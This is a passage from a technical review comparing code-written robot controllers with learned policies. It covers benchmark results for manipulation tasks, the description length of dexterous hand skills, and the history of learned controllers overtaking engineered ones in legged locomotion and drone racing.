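Wang and colleagues measured the delay on a two-armed robot that built a tower of five blocks and took it apart again. A frozen program took a median of 2.99 minutes. An agent that wrote its code during the task took 13.7 minutes, including 10.6 minutes of waiting for the language model. The other 3.1 minutes nearly match the program's total, so the waiting accounts for nearly all of the difference. On the tower and on tic-tac-toe, a language model that chose each movement directly took about ten to eleven times as long as the frozen program.

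COAP's frozen code takes a median of 0.3 milliseconds per control step on an ordinary processor, but about 25 longer calls per episode, which measure the scene and plan a movement, account for 99.4% of its decision time. Hu and colleagues estimate that COAP needs between 0.8% and 2.4% as much computation per episode as a VLA. They based this on published model sizes and did not time the VLAs.

A program can make decisions with little computation and still move the arm slowly. Wang and colleagues' robot took about 17 minutes to sort eight disks onto a peg and put them back, or roughly a minute each time it moved a disk. Some of this slowness is easy to remove. In tic-tac-toe, the coding agent cut the time for a game and reset from 573 to 536 seconds by replacing a series of raised stopping points with one smooth movement. Without timings for a program and a trained VLA on the same robot and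 task, we cannot tell which works faster.

### Results by type of task

For *rigid placement*, programs lead when the objects are few and their shapes are known, but trail in crowded scenes. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that COAP stacked bowls in 93.3% of episodes, compared with 74.7% for Simate-beta, the best leaderboard entry on 9 October. On filling a pen holder, COAP scored 24.0% and a world action model scored 42.0%. On packing objects into a box, COAP scored 0.7% and Simate-beta scored 17.3%.

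The box task is hard partly because gripping the box doesn't straighten it, a fact that is easy to write down. Gao and colleagues' agent kept trying to straighten the box this way. A page of guidance that included this fact raised the agent's successes from 8 to 26 out of 30. The agent still made decisions as it went, so the result doesn't prove that a fixed program could do the same, but it suggests that COAP's failure is at least partly a search gap.

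Programs have their clearest advantage on the six *Memory* tasks. COAP never failed on four of them and reached 89.9% on the group. A program can store information in a variable for as long as it runs, whereas many VLAs act on only the most recent images. Learned policies have been catching up, but WALL-OSS-1.0-lite reached only 56.0% on the group.

Learned policies no longer generally outperform programs at *precise insertion*, although results depend heavily on the part. In simulation, COAP inserted tubes in 94.7% of episodes and fastened screws in 91.3%, but inserted a key in only 39.3%. It had no working program for plugging in a charger, which the real robot in *ACE-CaP-0* did in 30 out of 30 attempts. In Gao and colleagues' development runs with the simulated charger, insertion always failed when the charger was tilted by three degrees or more, or released before the plug was fully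 seated. After their agent received instructions covering both problems, its successes rose from 9 to 28 out of 30.

Programs still struggle to plug in network cables. Wang and colleagues spent ten days trying to develop a program that could push an Ethernet connector into its port without help, but it failed in all four recorded attempts. When a language model checked progress and made decisions between movements, the robot succeeded in 10 of 17 attempts. A program with that success rate would have about a 3% chance of failing four times in a row, so the difference is probably real despite the small number of attempts. People also made checks during some of the pauses in the assisted runs.

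Learned components can be good at insertion too. GO-3 Nano Preview, an agent that directs a world action model, scored 76.0% on RoboDojo's Precision group, slightly above COAP's 75.1%. The purely learned policies on the same leaderboard scored about 35% at most, so they may struggle more with choosing and ordering fine movements than with making them.

The older belief has changed more for cloth than for other tasks in simulation, but less in practice. COAP folded a long-sleeved top in 90.0% of episodes, including those in randomised scenes, while the best result on the leaderboard in early October was Simate-beta's 78.0%. COAP needed only a few places to pinch the fabric and a sequence of movements, not a model of the whole shirt.

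Wang and colleagues also developed a towel-folding program for their real robot. At first, the gripper kept closing without catching the towel. The agent found that the program's stored table height was 25 to 35 mm too high, and changed the code to remeasure the height with the wrist camera before each grasp. The failures came from this measurement error, although they had looked like a problem with handling soft material. But the towel started flat, and the robot only had to fold it over. Taking a crumpled garment from a basket of mixed laundry is much harder, and of the systems discussed here, only $\pi^*_{0.6}$ has done comparable work in real homes.

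There is very little evidence either way on *fast motion*. In the closest RoboDojo tasks, the robot picks objects from a moving conveyor belt. COAP succeeded in 64.7% of episodes on one and 48.0% on another, both below its overall average. When a grasp fails, COAP can measure the object again and try a different grip, but a task such as catching a thrown object would leave no time for that. None of the RoboDojo tasks or the eight real tasks has this constraint.

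## Do dexterous hand skills have short descriptions?

Some dexterous hand skills have short descriptions. A soft robot hand, held palm up, can turn a cube to any of its 24 orientations with 30 lines of code and about 90 numbers. For harder tasks, such as using a rigid hand to move an object to almost any pose at any wrist angle, trained networks get the best results. Shorter descriptions of these skills may exist that nobody has found, so the results don't prove that the skills need long ones.

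### How to measure the length of a skill

The size of a representation gap depends on how long a program is allowed to be, so it helps to ask how long a program has to be. Take a programming language together with its ready-made primitives, and call the pair $P$. The *description length* of a skill is the length of the shortest program that reaches a success rate $s$:

$$L_P(s) = \min\{\,|p| : \text{program } p \text{ in } P \text{ succeeds at rate } s \text{ or better}\,\}$$

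Here $|p|$ is the length of the program, for example in characters. The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

Whether a hand skill has a short description depends heavily on $P$. If the library contains a function called `turn_cube("left")`, the program for turning a cube is one line long. By a standard theorem, switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one to the other. That constant hardly matters for a very long program but can be far larger than a thirty-line script.

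The size of any working controller is an upper limit on the skill's description length. In *One Hand to Rule Them All* (2026), the network that rotates a cube in a robot hand has hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. If it takes 100 readings and drives 16 joints, it has about 218,000 trained parameters, which fill about 870 kilobytes at four bytes each. A much shorter program might do the same job, just as a short rule can generate a list of the first million even numbers.

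Lower limits on program length are much harder to establish. Proving that no 200-character program can do the job would require ruling out about $10^{395}$ strings. Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied a far simpler case, a deterministic machine with finitely many states, and looked for plans that trade performance against description length. They proved that dynamic programming, the standard way to build an optimal plan one step at a time, can't solve the problem. Intuitively, an action may add almost no length if it repeats a pattern used elsewhere in the plan, and a step-by-step method can't take that into account.

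### Joints, friction and contact modes

An ordinary gripper closes its fingers on an object, and the arm then moves it. In *in-hand manipulation*, the fingers move the object relative to the palm, which requires many joints to work together. The LEAP hand, a common research model, has 16 joints, and other hands have 22. Because each finger has a limited reach, it must let go, move back and take hold again to keep turning the object, while the other fingers support the weight. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *DexMani* that each decision to support, release or touch again must both turn the object and leave the hand able to continue.

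Whether a fingertip sticks or slides depends on friction and how hard the finger presses. A camera measures neither, and the fingers often hide the point of contact.

A *contact mode* lists the state of every possible contact. If each of $n$ contacts can be open, sticking or sliding, there are up to $3^n$ modes, which is 9 for two contacts, 243 for five and 59,049 for ten.

Geometry rules out many of these combinations. *Lyapunov stability of a rigid body with two frictional contacts* (2016) considers a flat object on two fixed supports. Each contact can stick, slide left, slide right or separate, which gives 16 combinations. If one contact sticks, the object can only pivot about that point, so the other contact generally can't slide along its support. This rules out four combinations. The angles of the surfaces rule out two of the four in which both contacts slide. Ten remain, including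 the one in which the object stands still. *Passive Static Equilibrium with Frictional Contacts and Application to Grasp Stability Analysis* (2018) likewise explains that the count only seems exponential at first, because the contacts on a rigid object can't move independently. *Contact Mode Guided Motion Planning for Quasidynamic Dexterous Manipulation in 3D* (2021) gives 50 to 400 as the usual number of combinations for one object in three dimensions.

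Searching over even 100 modes is hard. If turning an object takes ten modes in a row, there are $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ possible sequences. But each one can be written in about nine bytes, and adding a one-byte target for each of 16 joints at each of the ten steps brings the total to about 170 bytes. The number of modes therefore affects how hard it is to find a good sequence, which contributes to the search gap, but has little effect on how long the program must be.

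A program gets long when it has to respond differently to many situations. If the cube slips at the fourth step of a fixed sequence, the remaining steps are wrong. The description length of a hand skill therefore depends on how many situations can arise and whether a simple rule covers them.

### Scripts for a soft hand

One way to keep a program short is to prevent most of those situations from arising. In *Surprisingly Robust In-Hand Manipulation*, Bhatt, Sieler and colleagues (2022) did this with the RBO Hand 3, whose silicone fingers bend as they fill with air. They watched how their own hands turned a cube, then copied the movement by adjusting the air in the robot hand's 16 actuators with the sliders of an audio mixing board. They saved all 16 settings at 13 moments, and a computer replayed them, moving smoothly between them. The whole skill is 208 numbers plus the timing. The replay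 uses no camera, touch sensor or model of the object.

The script turns a cube by 90 degrees and moves it back to where it started:

1. The little finger rises and keeps the cube near the middle and ring fingers.
2. The thumb and ring finger clamp the cube from either side.
3. The ring finger curls while the thumb straightens. The cube spins quickly, then stops because the two digits now form walls on both sides of it.
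4. The thumb pushes the cube flat against the ring finger, which corrects its angle.
5. Further pushes of the same kind move the cube back by one finger's width.

Most of these steps narrow the range of places where the cube could be, so the script doesn't need to measure the cube's position. Roboticists call such a movement a *manipulation funnel*. The script worked when the cube's starting position varied by up to 3.5 cm in one direction and 4.5 cm in the other, and its angle by up to 23 degrees. It also worked on seven objects, and when it took anywhere from 0.8 seconds to over a minute to run. Running in a loop, it turned a Rubik's cube 140 times before the cube fell out.

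*In-Hand Cube Reconfiguration* (Patidar, Sieler and Brock, 2023) describes an even simpler method for the same hand. The fingers only form walls, and the robot arm tilts the hand so that the cube slides or rolls under its own weight. If the cube sticks, the wrist wiggles by five degrees, five times a second. The five primitives are a roll, a spin and three shifts. Each consists of one hand shape (16 air settings) and one wrist tilt (two angles), so all five together take 90 numbers. They run on the same thirty lines of Python. A simple search finds a sequence of primitives that brings the cube to the desired orientation.

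Patidar and colleagues compared this system with a well-known result from OpenAI, which had trained a network with over a million parameters to turn a cube in a rigid five-fingered hand. In its best setting, with the wrist locked, OpenAI's hand averaged 26.4 rotations in a row out of a maximum of 50. The soft hand completed a plan of 40 movements in all three trials, but only 10 of the movements were rotations, and the rest were shifts. OpenAI's hand made at least 10 rotations in nine of its ten trials, so the comparison doesn't show that the script is more reliable. Across eight plans, the soft hand finished 17 of 24 trials, and six of the seven failures came at the last movement. The comparison does show that a very short program with a suitable hand can perform about as well as a very large network.

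### Does the soft hand do the work?

One objection is that the complexity has moved from the program into the silicone. Bhatt and colleagues largely agree, describing their method as outsourcing the control of contact to the hardware. In one demonstration, the hand holds a wooden ring between thumb and index finger. The actuators stop after half a second, but the ring keeps turning and the index finger moves with it, because the soft material responds continuously to the forces on it. A rigid hand would need sensors and code to do this, so the same 208 numbers would be useless on a hand with motors in its joints.

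The objection is right about the hand's role, but that role doesn't make the script any harder to read or edit. An engineer can see what each finger is supposed to do, and the same hand is used for every skill. Bhatt and colleagues consider the contact physics too complex to model analytically, so an assessor would have to rely on tests rather than a proof to show that the script works.

The short scripts also solve an easier problem. Bhatt and colleagues accept that their method can't put an object in an arbitrary pose. Their script fails with pyramids and spheres, and with objects heavy enough to bend the fingers. Patidar and colleagues' method needs the palm underneath the object, and it was less reliable with shapes other than a cube. The backward shift worked in 8 of 20 attempts with a prism, compared with 18 of 20 with the cube.

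### Planners and proofs

Another kind of short description consists of a physics model, a goal and a search procedure. Contact makes the search difficult because a finger 5 mm from a cube exerts no force on it, and still exerts none after moving 1 mm closer. Small movements therefore give the planner no information that touching the cube would help. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (2022) solves this by smoothing the contact model, so that a simulated finger pushes weakly from a distance and harder as the gap closes. The planner can then calculate how a small finger movement would shift the object, without listing contact modes.

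It uses these calculations to grow a tree of reachable poses. It picks a random pose as a target, finds the pose in the tree from which the target looks easiest to reach, takes a step from there towards the target, and adds the resulting pose to the tree. It repeats this until a branch reaches the goal. The physics model also ignores momentum from one step to the next, which makes the outcome of long plans easier to predict.

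Engineers can read the model and the goal, but, as with model predictive control, no line of code specifies when a finger lets go. The quality of the plan also depends on the accuracy of the contact model. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) describes analytical methods of this kind as interpretable but sensitive to model errors, and hard to extend to hands with many joints, varied objects and long tasks.

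Proofs that short programs exist are available only for much simpler worlds. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* considers a flat, deterministic world divided into regions, each of which allows movement only in certain directions. Its programs are made of loops that tell the agent which edge to head for from each edge, until it reaches a subgoal. For any such world with $R$ regions and a reachable goal, there is a program that takes the fewest possible moves and whose length grows no faster than $R^4$. The regions have at most $R^2$ edges between them, and the program needs at most one loop for each edge that the path discovers. The loop for the $m$-th edge needs at most $12m$ instructions, so the total is at most

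$$\sum_{m=1}^{R^2} 12m \approx 6R^4$$

For a spiral-shaped world with five regions, the limit is 3,900 instructions, but the actual program takes about a dozen lines.

Loops keep the program short because the agent can repeat the same instructions each time it goes round the spiral, just as the soft hand can turn a cube 140 times with one script. But the proof assumes a known map and movements that never slip, and it applies only in two dimensions. In three dimensions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the goal is reachable, and the pose of an object in a hand has six dimensions. A particular hand skill may still have a short program, but this proof doesn't guarantee one.

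### What learned hands can do

*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes reinforcement learning in simulation as the main method for in-hand reorientation. The most demanding recent example is *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), in which a rigid LEAP hand moved a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck through a series of goal poses, with the wrist at six orientations. A goal counted as reached if the object was within 2 cm and 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of the target.

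With exact object positions from a motion-capture system, the networks reached 95.2% of goals and dropped the object 16 times. Adding a network that corrects risky actions reduced the drops to 4 but also lowered the success rate to 91.5%. With only a depth camera on the wrist, the networks reached 72% of goals and dropped the object 88 times. The evaluation covered 4,800 goals across four versions. If each version had the same number of goals, the one with motion capture and no correction dropped the object about once in 75 goals.

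These networks took a lot of training. Chuang and colleagues trained a separate network for each object, drew practice goals from more than 420,000 computer-generated grasps per object, and varied the friction and many other properties of the simulation. Learning doesn't guarantee a high success rate either. Chen and colleagues' method learns from how human hands change their grip. It averaged 57.5% success in a rotation task on the LEAP hand, which was still better than the other methods they tried.

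A general language model is not yet a substitute for this training. When the Galbot Team (2026) let GPT-6 Astra command the finger joints directly in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the model kept hold of a block but turned it too slowly.

The success of large networks is weak evidence that no short program exists. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) contrasts tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a compact set of rules for playing Go well, and any short list leaves out a great deal that would improve play. In-hand manipulation could be like either game, and which one it resembles may differ from skill to skill.

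Rotation about a single axis looks fairly simple. The survey describes the HORA policy, which was trained only on simulated cylinders and then rotated dozens of real objects using the hand's joint readings alone. Skills also seem to share a lot of structure. *TacBPM* (2026) compresses patterns of finger movement into a model that can be reused for new tasks, whereas policies trained for one task often need retraining when the object's shape changes. But the compressed model is still a neural network, so engineers don't get rules they can read.

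### A short recipe for a long controller

In *Eureka* (2023), a language model wrote a reward function that was used to train a simulated hand to spin a pen between its fingers. The reward function is a short program that scores how well the hand is doing, but it contains no instructions for moving a finger. The skill itself is in a trained network, so the result isn't evidence that the skill has a short program. The network first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, and then to pass through a sequence of spinning poses. Policies that had only the first stage of training, or that trained on spinning from scratch, couldn't complete a single full cycle.

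The same distinction applies to training in general. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. For image recognition, a full description of the trained network must also include the large set of pictures it learned from, which *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) calls undeniably non-compact. A hand that learns in simulation needs no such data set, so its training code, the simulator and a fixed random seed are enough to reproduce the network exactly.

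Under the definition given earlier, that recipe is a program for the skill, and it could well be shorter than the list of weights. But it is useless as a readable controller. In *One Hand to Rule Them All*, training a policy for one hand took about 500 million simulated steps, and someone with only the recipe would have to repeat them all to find out what the thumb will do next. The recipe also has no line to edit if the thumb lets go too early. Changing the reward and retraining may fix the thumb but alter everything else. For description length to tell us about readability, its definition must also require the program to calculate each action directly from the readings, within the time available (a twentieth of a second for Chuang and colleagues' hand), without first training a network.

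### Hand skills as code in 2026

*PyRUA-Dex* (Ruan, Lv and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent attempt to write hand skills as readable code. Its coding agents wrote programs for pairs of robot hands with 6 to 22 driven joints per hand. Each program is divided into stages, such as grasping a tool and placing it in a box. Each stage checks its own result, and the program can rerun stages that fail. The programs detect contact mostly by comparing a finger joint's commanded angle with its measured angle, because the measured angle lags when the finger meets an object.

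Eight agents first explored each task in parallel. A single agent then improved the program by repeatedly working on its least reliable stage. The success rates of the stages multiply, as they do for the steps of a grasp, so one unreliable stage lowers the success rate of the whole program. In one test, pinching a pair of tongs, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% during this second phase. The early failures therefore occurred entirely because the agents had not yet found a program that worked.

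On Bench2Dex, a set of 26 simulated two-handed tasks, the finished programs succeeded in 60.6% of episodes, compared with 58.6% for the best trained policy. On 15 of the tasks, they beat whichever trained policy did best on that task. Their largest lead was on playing a piano melody (99.5% to 32.0%). They almost never succeeded at three tasks: putting a frying pan on its stand, pouring from a bottle held in the air, and completing a jigsaw.

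Ruan and colleagues conclude that "Coding agents write motion well and sustained contact poorly." They think this is partly because programs act through fixed targets and thresholds, which suit grasping better than continuous control of force. The simulated touch sensors were also crude and responded only to flat surfaces that met the fingertip squarely, so some of the loss may come from poor sensing. Trained networks had trouble with contact too. On an assembly task from another benchmark, the programs succeeded in only 34.0% of episodes, but the best trained policy succeeded in 4.7%.

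The programs are not short. The one for putting away two screwdrivers and using a hammer has 2,241 lines in 22 files and succeeds 37% of the time. The line count is again only an upper limit on the length needed, because the agents aimed for a high success rate and were not rewarded for brevity. But it excludes the shared library, which includes the SAM 3 vision network.

Whether to count the library depends on how many tasks use it. *SkillZip* (2026), which shortens written instructions for AI agents, applies a principle called *minimum description length*, under which a shared part is worth defining if the definition and all references to it are together shorter than the repeated copies. If 26 programs each need the same 200 lines for checking a grasp, repeating them takes 5,200 lines. One shared function with a two-line call in each program takes 252, and an engineer has to read the function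 only once. A function such as `turn_cube()` that serves a single task saves nothing, because it only moves the code from the program to the library. Ruan and colleagues' library does save length by this test, since the same functions drive every hand in their experiments. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) applies the principle to learned skills, but has to approximate the complexity of the networks by limiting the number of skills, so the description length of a neural part of a library is hard to state exactly.

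Ruan and colleagues' programs made a real robot with two 22-joint hands play the piano, stack cubes and write with a brush, but the researchers measured reliability only in simulation. None of the 37 tasks in their two benchmarks is in-hand reorientation. A more direct test would be to give the same coding agents Chuang and colleagues' task, with the same rigid hand, objects and motion-capture data. If an agent's program reached 95% of the goals, the program's length would be a new upper limit on the skill's description length.

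## Why did learned controllers overtake engineered ones in legged locomotion and drone racing?

Engineered controllers for legged robots and racing drones relied on simplified physics models, and they slowed down or crashed when the real ground, motors or air didn't match the model. Learned controllers overtook them mainly because training in simulations whose physics varied between episodes produced policies that tolerate such mismatches. Most of the engineered controllers they overtook were planners built around a physics model rather than short readable programs, so this history is only weak evidence about how well a program could do. In 2024, an engineered drone controller matched the lap times of the best learned policy after researchers improved its model and tuned it for speed.

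### How engineers made robots walk

A walking robot pushes off whichever feet are on the ground, so an engineered controller begins with a *gait schedule*, a timetable of which feet touch the ground and when. In a trot, one diagonal pair of feet carries the body while the other swings forward, and then they swap. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) points out that engineers design these patterns by hand. Fixing the schedule saves a lot of computation. If each of four feet could be up or down at each of ten planning steps, the controller would have $2^{40}$ patterns to consider, or about a trillion.

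Model predictive control (MPC) then decides how hard each foot should push. To keep the calculation fast, many controllers treat the robot as a single rigid block on weightless legs:

$$m\ddot{p} = m g + \sum_{i \in S} f_i, \qquad |f_i^{\text{side}}| \le \mu f_i^{\text{up}}$$

Here $m$ is the robot's mass, $p$ is its body's position, $g$ is gravity (pointing down), $f_i$ is the force on foot $i$, and $S$ is the set of feet the schedule puts on the ground. The second condition rules out slipping, which happens when a foot's sideways force exceeds the coefficient of friction $\mu$ times its upward force. A similar equation covers rotation. Each time it plans, the controller searches for forces that keep the body close to the desired speed and height.

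*Whole-body control* turns this plan into a torque for every joint, while also moving the swinging feet to their next footholds.

A wrong number in the model, such as the friction coefficient $\mu$, can make the robot fall. With $\mu = 0.5$, the feet can push sideways with at most half the robot's weight, enough to accelerate it at 4.9 m/s². On a greasy floor with $\mu = 0.1$, the limit is about 1 m/s². If the controller still assumes 0.5 and plans to brake at 3 m/s², the feet will slide.

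Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum* describes the same difficulty for Atlas, its humanoid robot. A simple model leaves out important details, while a complex one may take too long to compute. For parkour and dance, the model included only Atlas's centre of mass and total inertia. The company later extended it to every joint and to the object in the robot's hands. With the extended model, Atlas threw a 7.8 kg tool bag onto a scaffold and jogged over boxes while holding a 15.9 kg bar. MPC can therefore produce very athletic movement when the model is good.

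Other designs split the work into smaller modules. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee et al., 2019) describes a popular one that picks the next foothold by treating the robot as a point mass, plans a path for the foot, and follows the path with a PID controller. Engineers could tune each module separately because its output was a physical quantity, such as body height. But tuning took months for each new robot or manoeuvre, and the approximations held only if the robot accelerated slowly and kept its body upright.

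Engineered controllers also needed rules for rough ground. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo et al., 2020) describes controllers in which a state machine triggers a reflex when estimated contact or slip crosses a threshold. Of these designs, this is the closest to a programmatic policy. Engineers kept adding rules for new situations, but mud or vegetation could still make the estimates wrong.

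### Training in simulation

Hwangbo and colleagues trained a network for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog, in four steps:

1. They built a simulator from textbook mechanics for the rigid parts. Since the motors were too complicated to model that way, they trained a small network to predict each motor's torque, using less than four minutes of data from the real robot.
2. They made 30 versions of the simulated robot, with the masses of its parts varying by up to 15% and their centres of mass by up to 2 cm.
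3. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy on these robots. A quarter of a billion simulated steps took about four hours on a desktop computer.
4. They copied the policy to the real robot without changing it.

Policies trained without the motor network fell on their first step, whether the simulation used ideal motors or a conventional motor model that the researchers had spent more than a week tuning.

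Varying the simulated physics is called *domain randomisation*. If $\phi$ stands for the masses, friction and other properties of one simulated world, training looks for the policy with the best average return over many such worlds:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi, \phi)\right]$$

A policy that works only when $\mu$ is exactly 0.5 scores badly in most of these worlds, so training favours policies that work across the whole range. In any one world, these policies can perform somewhat worse than a policy tuned to it, as Hwangbo and colleagues acknowledge.

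Rough terrain required another method, because Lee and colleagues found that a network trained directly on hills and steps, using only the real robot's sensors, failed to learn in a reasonable time. They therefore trained a *privileged teacher*, a policy that receives the exact shape of the ground and the state of every contact from the simulator. The teacher learned quickly, and a student network then learned to copy its actions using only a history of joint and balance readings. This is distillation, which is also used to copy networks into decision trees, but here the student is limited by its information rather than its size. To act like the teacher, it has to infer from those readings whether a foot has slipped or hit something. The simulator also kept adjusting the terrain so that it was hard for the robot but not impossible.

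### What the tests on ANYmal found

Both studies compared their networks with the best engineered controllers available for the same robot.

| Test | Engineered | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in speed, 2019 (m/s) | 0.231 | 0.143 |
| Average error in turning rate, 2019 (rad/s) | 0.278 | 0.174 |
| Average torque, 2019 (Nm) | 11.7 | 8.23 |
| Average mechanical power, 2019 (W) | 97.3 | 78.1 |
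| Top speed, 2019 (m/s) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Speed on moss, 2020 (m/s) | 0.199 | 0.452 |
| Speed in mud, 2020 (m/s) | 0.197 | 0.338 |
| Speed in vegetation, 2020 (m/s) | Failed | 0.248 |

The engineered controller of 2019 was probably not a weak baseline, because Dario Bellicoso, who had led its development, was also an author of the study. Some of its higher power use came from its gait. The first four rows compare the network with a bouncing trot, the only engineered gait that could reliably reach 1 m/s. A slower engineered walk used about as much power as the network. The network still needed less torque than either engineered gait because it walked with straighter knees, which the engineered controller could not do without falling much more often.

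The speeds on moss and in mud understate the learned controller's lead because Lee and colleagues measured the engineered controller only while it was walking successfully, and a person reset the robot after each fall. The learned controller never failed in these tests. With a 10 kg load that had never appeared in training, it climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm, while the engineered controller could not climb any. It also kept its footing on a wet whiteboard where the engineered controller fell.

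The network succeeded in mud even though its training had included only rigid ground. It had also developed a reflex that nobody programmed. When a foot caught on a step, the robot lifted that foot higher. It reacted properly even when the obstacle hit its shin, which a scripted reflex triggered by a signal from the foot would miss. The same network replaced an engineered controller on a team's robots in an underground search competition, and the robots completed four one-hour missions without a fall.

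That network could not detect a step before touching it. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) added a map of terrain heights, built from the robot's cameras or laser scanner. During training, the researchers corrupted the map with noise, gaps and offsets, so the student learned to use it when it was reliable and to depend on what it sensed through its legs when it wasn't, as in deep snow, where the map shows a surface that the feet sink through.

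The new controller reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while the blind one began to fail at 20 cm. It also walked twice as fast on flat ground, at 1.2 m/s. On a 2.2 km mountain trail in Switzerland, ANYmal took 78 minutes without falling, compared with a hiking planner's estimate of 76 minutes. Both controllers were learned, so the gains show the value of perception but are not evidence against MPC.

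### Humanoids and Spot

Direct tests of MPC against reinforcement learning on the same physical robot are still uncommon. *MOBIUS* (2025) reports one on a robot that can walk on two legs, crawl and climb. When the standing robot was pushed for a tenth of a second, the engineered controller failed if the push changed the body's speed by about 0.05 m/s, while the learned one stayed up at 0.25 m/s. The learned controller also drifted less in unintended directions, although it followed forward speed commands slightly less accurately. *MOBIUS* attributes the difference to the robot's asymmetric body, which is hard to model, so the gap might be smaller on a robot with simpler mechanics.

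Boston Dynamics gradually changed its method even though its engineered controller was already reliable. According to the company's *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, the controller in its four-legged robot Spot ran dozens of MPC calculations in parallel, each with a different pattern of steps, and used a scoring function to choose the best result, all within a millisecond. Spot averaged hundreds of hours between falls. But the parallel calculations used a lot of computing power and energy, and changing the scoring function to fix one kind of fall could cause others.

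The company therefore trained a policy in over a million simulations to take over this part of the work, and kept MPC for balance and movement. When a test robot fell in a way the simulator could reproduce, engineers added that situation to the training or test set. Boston Dynamics reports that Spot now falls less often, even on very slippery surfaces, but that the design still has most of the limitations of its physics model.

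Other researchers removed MPC from Spot altogether. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents the first public demonstration of a policy that controls Spot's joints directly from sensor readings. It also measures how closely simulated data matched data from the real robot. Boston Dynamics reports that direct access to the joints allowed Spot to run much faster.

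The company now trains Atlas to perform whole movements. *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work* (Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi) describes how the 2026 version learned to pick up and carry a small fridge. An animator's sketch guided the movement, and the policy practised for millions of simulated hours with fridges of varying weight, position and grip. Training covered loads of 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kg), but the real robot carried more than 100 pounds (45 kg), almost three times the weight of the bar that the older Atlas held under MPC. The two robots have different motors and bodies, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the software alone.

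### Drone racing

The aim of drone racing is to fly through a series of gates in the shortest time. In 2019, the best autonomous drone took 11 seconds to complete a course that the professional pilot Gabriel Kocher flew in six (Fortune, 2019).

Engineers had two main ways of flying such a course. *Trajectory tracking* calculates the fastest possible flight in advance, which can take hours, and then uses MPC to keep the drone close to that plan. The controller minimises

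$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} \left( \lVert x_k - x_k^{\text{ref}} \rVert_Q^2 + \lVert u_k - u_k^{\text{ref}} \rVert_R^2 \right)$$

where $x_k$ is the drone's state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the motor command, "ref" marks the planned values, and $Q$ and $R$ set how much each kind of error matters. The weakness of this method is that the fastest plan uses all of the available thrust. If the drone drifts off course, it has no power left to correct the error.

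*Contouring control* follows a path without a timetable. It minimises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} \lVert e_k \rVert_Q^2 - \rho\,\theta_N$$

where $e_k$ is the distance from the path, $\theta_N$ is the distance covered along the path by the end of the planning period, and $\rho$ sets how much speed matters compared with accuracy. The drone can slow down or speed up as needed, and *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021) explains that the path doesn't even have to be one the drone could fly exactly.

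Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared both methods with a neural policy. Its reward at each step was mainly the reduction in the distance to the centre of the next gate:

$$r_k = \lVert g - p_{k-1} \rVert - \lVert g - p_k \rVert - b\lVert \omega_k \rVert$$

Here $g$ is the centre of the gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position, and the last term is a small penalty for rotating quickly. The penalty for a crash was 10 points. All three methods used the same simple model of the drone, for planning or training. The researchers then tested them on that model, on a more realistic one and on a real drone.

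| Drone | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

On the simple model, the engineered controllers flew faster laps than the network, but they crashed more often. On the real drone, engineers could make them reliable only by slowing them down. With a limit on thrust, trajectory tracking completed every lap but took 6.12 seconds. Contouring control took 5.8 seconds after an expert had tuned it at the track.

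Song and colleagues also raced a learned policy against three champion pilots in June 2022, and it set the best lap times. Cameras around the arena gave the policy almost perfect measurements of the drone's position, and it reacted with less delay than the humans.

Swift was the first system to beat champion pilots using only the sensors on the drone, as *Race to Recovery* (2026) recounts. In races reported in 2023, it faced the same three pilots on a seven-gate course and won 15 of 25. Its best time was about half a second faster than the best human time.

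A drone from Delft University of Technology won an official competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It beat 13 other autonomous teams and then the human finalists, using one forward-facing camera and reaching 95.8 km/h, according to Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*. Tom's Hardware's *AI drone beats human champions for the first time at Abu Dhabi* reports that the drone's neural network sent commands straight to the motors, without a separate controller.

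A human pilot, Minchan Kim of South Korea, won the next edition in January 2026. He beat a drone from the Abu Dhabi team TII Racing in a best-of-nine final after the drone made a mistake (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). TII had flown the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, ahead of the Delft team's 12.832 (Dronelife, 2026, *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance*). These races compare whole systems, including cameras and race tactics, so they can't settle which kind of controller is better.

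### A better objective or a better optimiser?

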